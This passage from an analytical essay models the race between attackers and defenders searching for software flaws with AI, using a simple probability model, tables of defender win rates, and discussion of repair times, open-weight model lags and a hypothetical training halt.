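That defender has to be willing to do the work. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that theories of this kind assume that defenders invest more as risk rises. Many companies don't. They run old software, have few security staff and spend more only after an attack. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If defenders' effort stays near zero while attackers' effort grows, the attackers never reach the part of the curve where they start to lose.

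### Spending more tokens than the attacker

A simpler argument became popular in April 2026. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) starts from AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated 32-step network attack. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (about $12,500). More importantly, the models AISI tested kept making progress as their token budgets grew, with no sign of levelling off.

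Breunig concludes that a defender has to spend more tokens looking for exploits in a system than attackers will. He compares this to Bitcoin-style "proof of work", in which success depends on raw computing effort rather than cleverness. He expects developers to add a hardening phase in which agents look for exploits until the money runs out. He also thinks companies should spend together on securing the open-source libraries they share, although attackers will spend more on those libraries too. How much spending is enough would depend on what an exploit sells for.

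The argument is a useful budgeting rule, but it goes beyond its evidence. AISI tested models on a network that had a route through it, and the models got further along that route when they had more tokens. Finding a new flaw in code that somebody has already searched with the same tool is a different task, and Böhme and Falk's results suggest that returns on that task fall steeply.

Outspending the attacker also doesn't guarantee safety, because the defender's coverage of the program matters more than the ratio of the budgets. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with ten flaws, a defender who outspends the attacker two to one might find five flaws while the attacker finds 2.5, which would still leave the attacker with 1.25 zero-days on average.

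Defenders who fix a flaw "deny it to attackers forever", as Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, but attackers can spread the effort of developing an exploit across many targets. He thinks the outcome depends partly on whether defenders pool their findings, since otherwise each has to repeat the same search.

### The race in numbers

None of these theories includes the time it takes to repair a flaw. The calculation below adds it, using invented inputs, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

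Attackers, taken together, find a given flaw at a steady rate of *a* times per year, and defenders find it at *k* times that rate, or *k* × *a*. If *k* is 3, defenders are three times as likely as attackers to find the flaw in any given week. Defenders then need *d* years to write the fix and get it installed, and they win if attackers haven't found the flaw by then.

Defenders find the flaw first with probability k/(k+1), just as somebody who holds three of four raffle tickets wins three times in four. Attackers must then fail to find it for another d years, which has probability exp(−a×d), the same formula that gives the chance of an embargo holding. The chance that defenders win is the product of the two:

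k/(k+1) × exp(−a×d)

If a is one per year and d is 0.25 years (three months), defenders win 39% of the time when k is 1 and 58% when k is 3, with frozen models on both sides. RAND's old estimates of rediscovery imply a value of a much lower than one, while popular software in 2026 probably has flaws for which a is much higher.

Then a new AI model makes searching four times as fast. If both sides get it on the same day, a becomes 4 and k stays the same, so defenders are as likely as before to find the flaw first. But attackers now search four times as fast during the three months of repair, so the defenders' overall chances fall by half.

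| Situation | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen models on both sides | 39% | 58% |
| New model, both sides at once | 18% | 28% |
| New model, attackers get it 0.4 years later | 51% | 70% |

In the last row, defenders search at the new speed from the start, while attackers search at the old speed for 0.4 years (nearly five months) and then speed up. The simple formula no longer works because the attackers' rate changes partway through. The chance that attackers haven't found the flaw after u years is exp(−u) for the first 0.4 years, and exp(−0.4) × exp(−4(u − 0.4)) after that. The result is the chance that defenders find the flaw at each moment, multiplied by the chance that attackers still haven't found it three months later, added up over all moments.

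Most of the gain comes from the first 0.15 years (eight weeks), because flaws that defenders find in that time are fixed before the attackers' new model arrives. Defenders find 45% of flaws in those weeks with k at 1, and 83% with k at 3. These early finds account for 33 points of the 51% in the table and 62 points of the 70%.

### What defenders get from access, speed and a lead

White-box access, private reports and a working build raise k, because they make the same AI model more productive for the defender. But their value is limited, because attackers can still find a flaw during the three months of repair. Even if defenders found every flaw immediately, they would win 78% of the time with frozen models and 37% after both sides got the faster model. The controlled experiments on source code suggest that k is closer to 1 than to 3, at least for software that attackers can decompile.

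Shortening the repair becomes more valuable as searching speeds up:

| Situation | Fix takes three months | Fix takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen models, k = 1 | 39% | 46% |
| Frozen models, k = 3 | 58% | 69% |
| New model for both at once, k = 1 | 18% | 36% |
| New model for both at once, k = 3 | 28% | 54% |

With frozen models and three-month repairs, a defender would gain more by raising k from 1 to 3 than by cutting the repair time to one month. Once both sides have the faster model, cutting the repair time would help more, and would make up for nearly all the harm that model causes.

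If attackers get the new model exactly one repair time (d years) after defenders, the defenders' chance is the same as with frozen models, whatever k is and however much faster the new model is. This is because attackers search at the old speed for exactly as long as a repair takes, and after that both sides are faster in the same proportion. A longer lead raises the defenders' chance, and a shorter one lowers it.

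AISI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months. An organisation that installs fixes within a month gains from that lead. A typical enterprise gains little and may even lose, because it may need three to five months to get from a private report to an installed fix, by Tuskira's estimate. The same frontier model release could therefore help Mozilla but harm a hospital that is slow to install fixes.

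### Testing the assumptions

The calculation covers a single flaw. A program with ten such flaws, each with a 58% chance of being safe, has about one chance in 200 of keeping all ten from attackers. The percentages are more useful for comparing situations than for judging whether a program is secure.

Real flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. With k = 3 and three-month repairs, defenders win 6% of the races for an easy flaw that attackers would find ten times a year, and 73% of those for a hard flaw that attackers would find once in ten years. If both sides get the faster model together, defenders almost certainly lose the race for the easy flaw but still win 68% of those for the hard one. The change is much larger for flaws that no existing AI model can find, because these were safe only while nobody was finding them, and a model that can find them lets both sides race for them.

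The calculation leaves out the patch gap, during which attackers can work from the published fix. Suppose an operator installs a fix two weeks after its release, and attackers need two weeks on average to turn a fix into an attack. If the whole repair still takes three months, the 39% for frozen models falls to 15% and the 58% to 22%. Operators can prevent that loss by installing fixes sooner, but maintainers can't prevent it.

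Defenders do better with new code. If a vendor searches a new product for three months before release, attackers can't see the code yet, and the vendor can hold the product back until it has fixed what it finds. With k at 3, the vendor finds 53% of the flaws in that time with today's models and 95% with the faster new model. Including the race after release, defenders win 80% of the time with today's models and 96% with the new one, even if attackers get it on the same day. With k at 1, they win 52% and 70% of the time. Schneier reasons differently but also expects AI to favour defenders of new software. He is much less confident about old software, some of which nobody can patch.

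A halt would therefore hurt defenders more on future code than on existing code. How much more depends on how many flaws developers add, and Murphy and Stone note that even bug fixes can introduce new ones.

Assuming steady effort is another simplification. Defenders who get a new AI model usually scan everything at once, sending maintainers hundreds of reports in the same month. If these reports doubled the repair time to six months, the 0.4-year lead would be too short to cover it. Defenders with k = 3 would then win 34% of the time, down from 58% with frozen models and normal queues.

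Attackers may also hold flaws that they found years ago, and what matters then is how long those flaws stay usable. Defenders take 1/(k×a) + d years on average to find and fix such a flaw. With k at 3, that is about seven months with frozen models and four months with the faster one. With k at 1, it is 15 months and six. A new AI model therefore helps defenders against old stockpiles even if attackers get it at the same time, because attackers gain nothing by finding a flaw twice, although they can use the model to replace the flaws they lose. Schneier expects attackers who find a flaw that nobody else has to use it either sparingly, to avoid detection, or as widely as possible before a fix arrives.

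The assumption that matters most for a training halt is that attackers stop training too. If they keep training and their searches become four times as fast while defenders keep their frozen models, defenders win 7% of the time with k at 1 and 16% with k at 3. Defenders would win 18% and 28% of the time if both sides had the new model, so defenders facing such an attacker would want it even without a head start.

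Those figures assume that every attacker breaks the halt, but criminals who rely on released models can't. If one government supplied a quarter of all the attackers' searching and only its share became four times as fast, defenders would win 23% of the time with k at 1 and 41% with k at 3. The quarter is a guess, and it doesn't apply to flaws that no frozen model can find. Only the government would be searching for those, so defenders would have no chance of finding them first.
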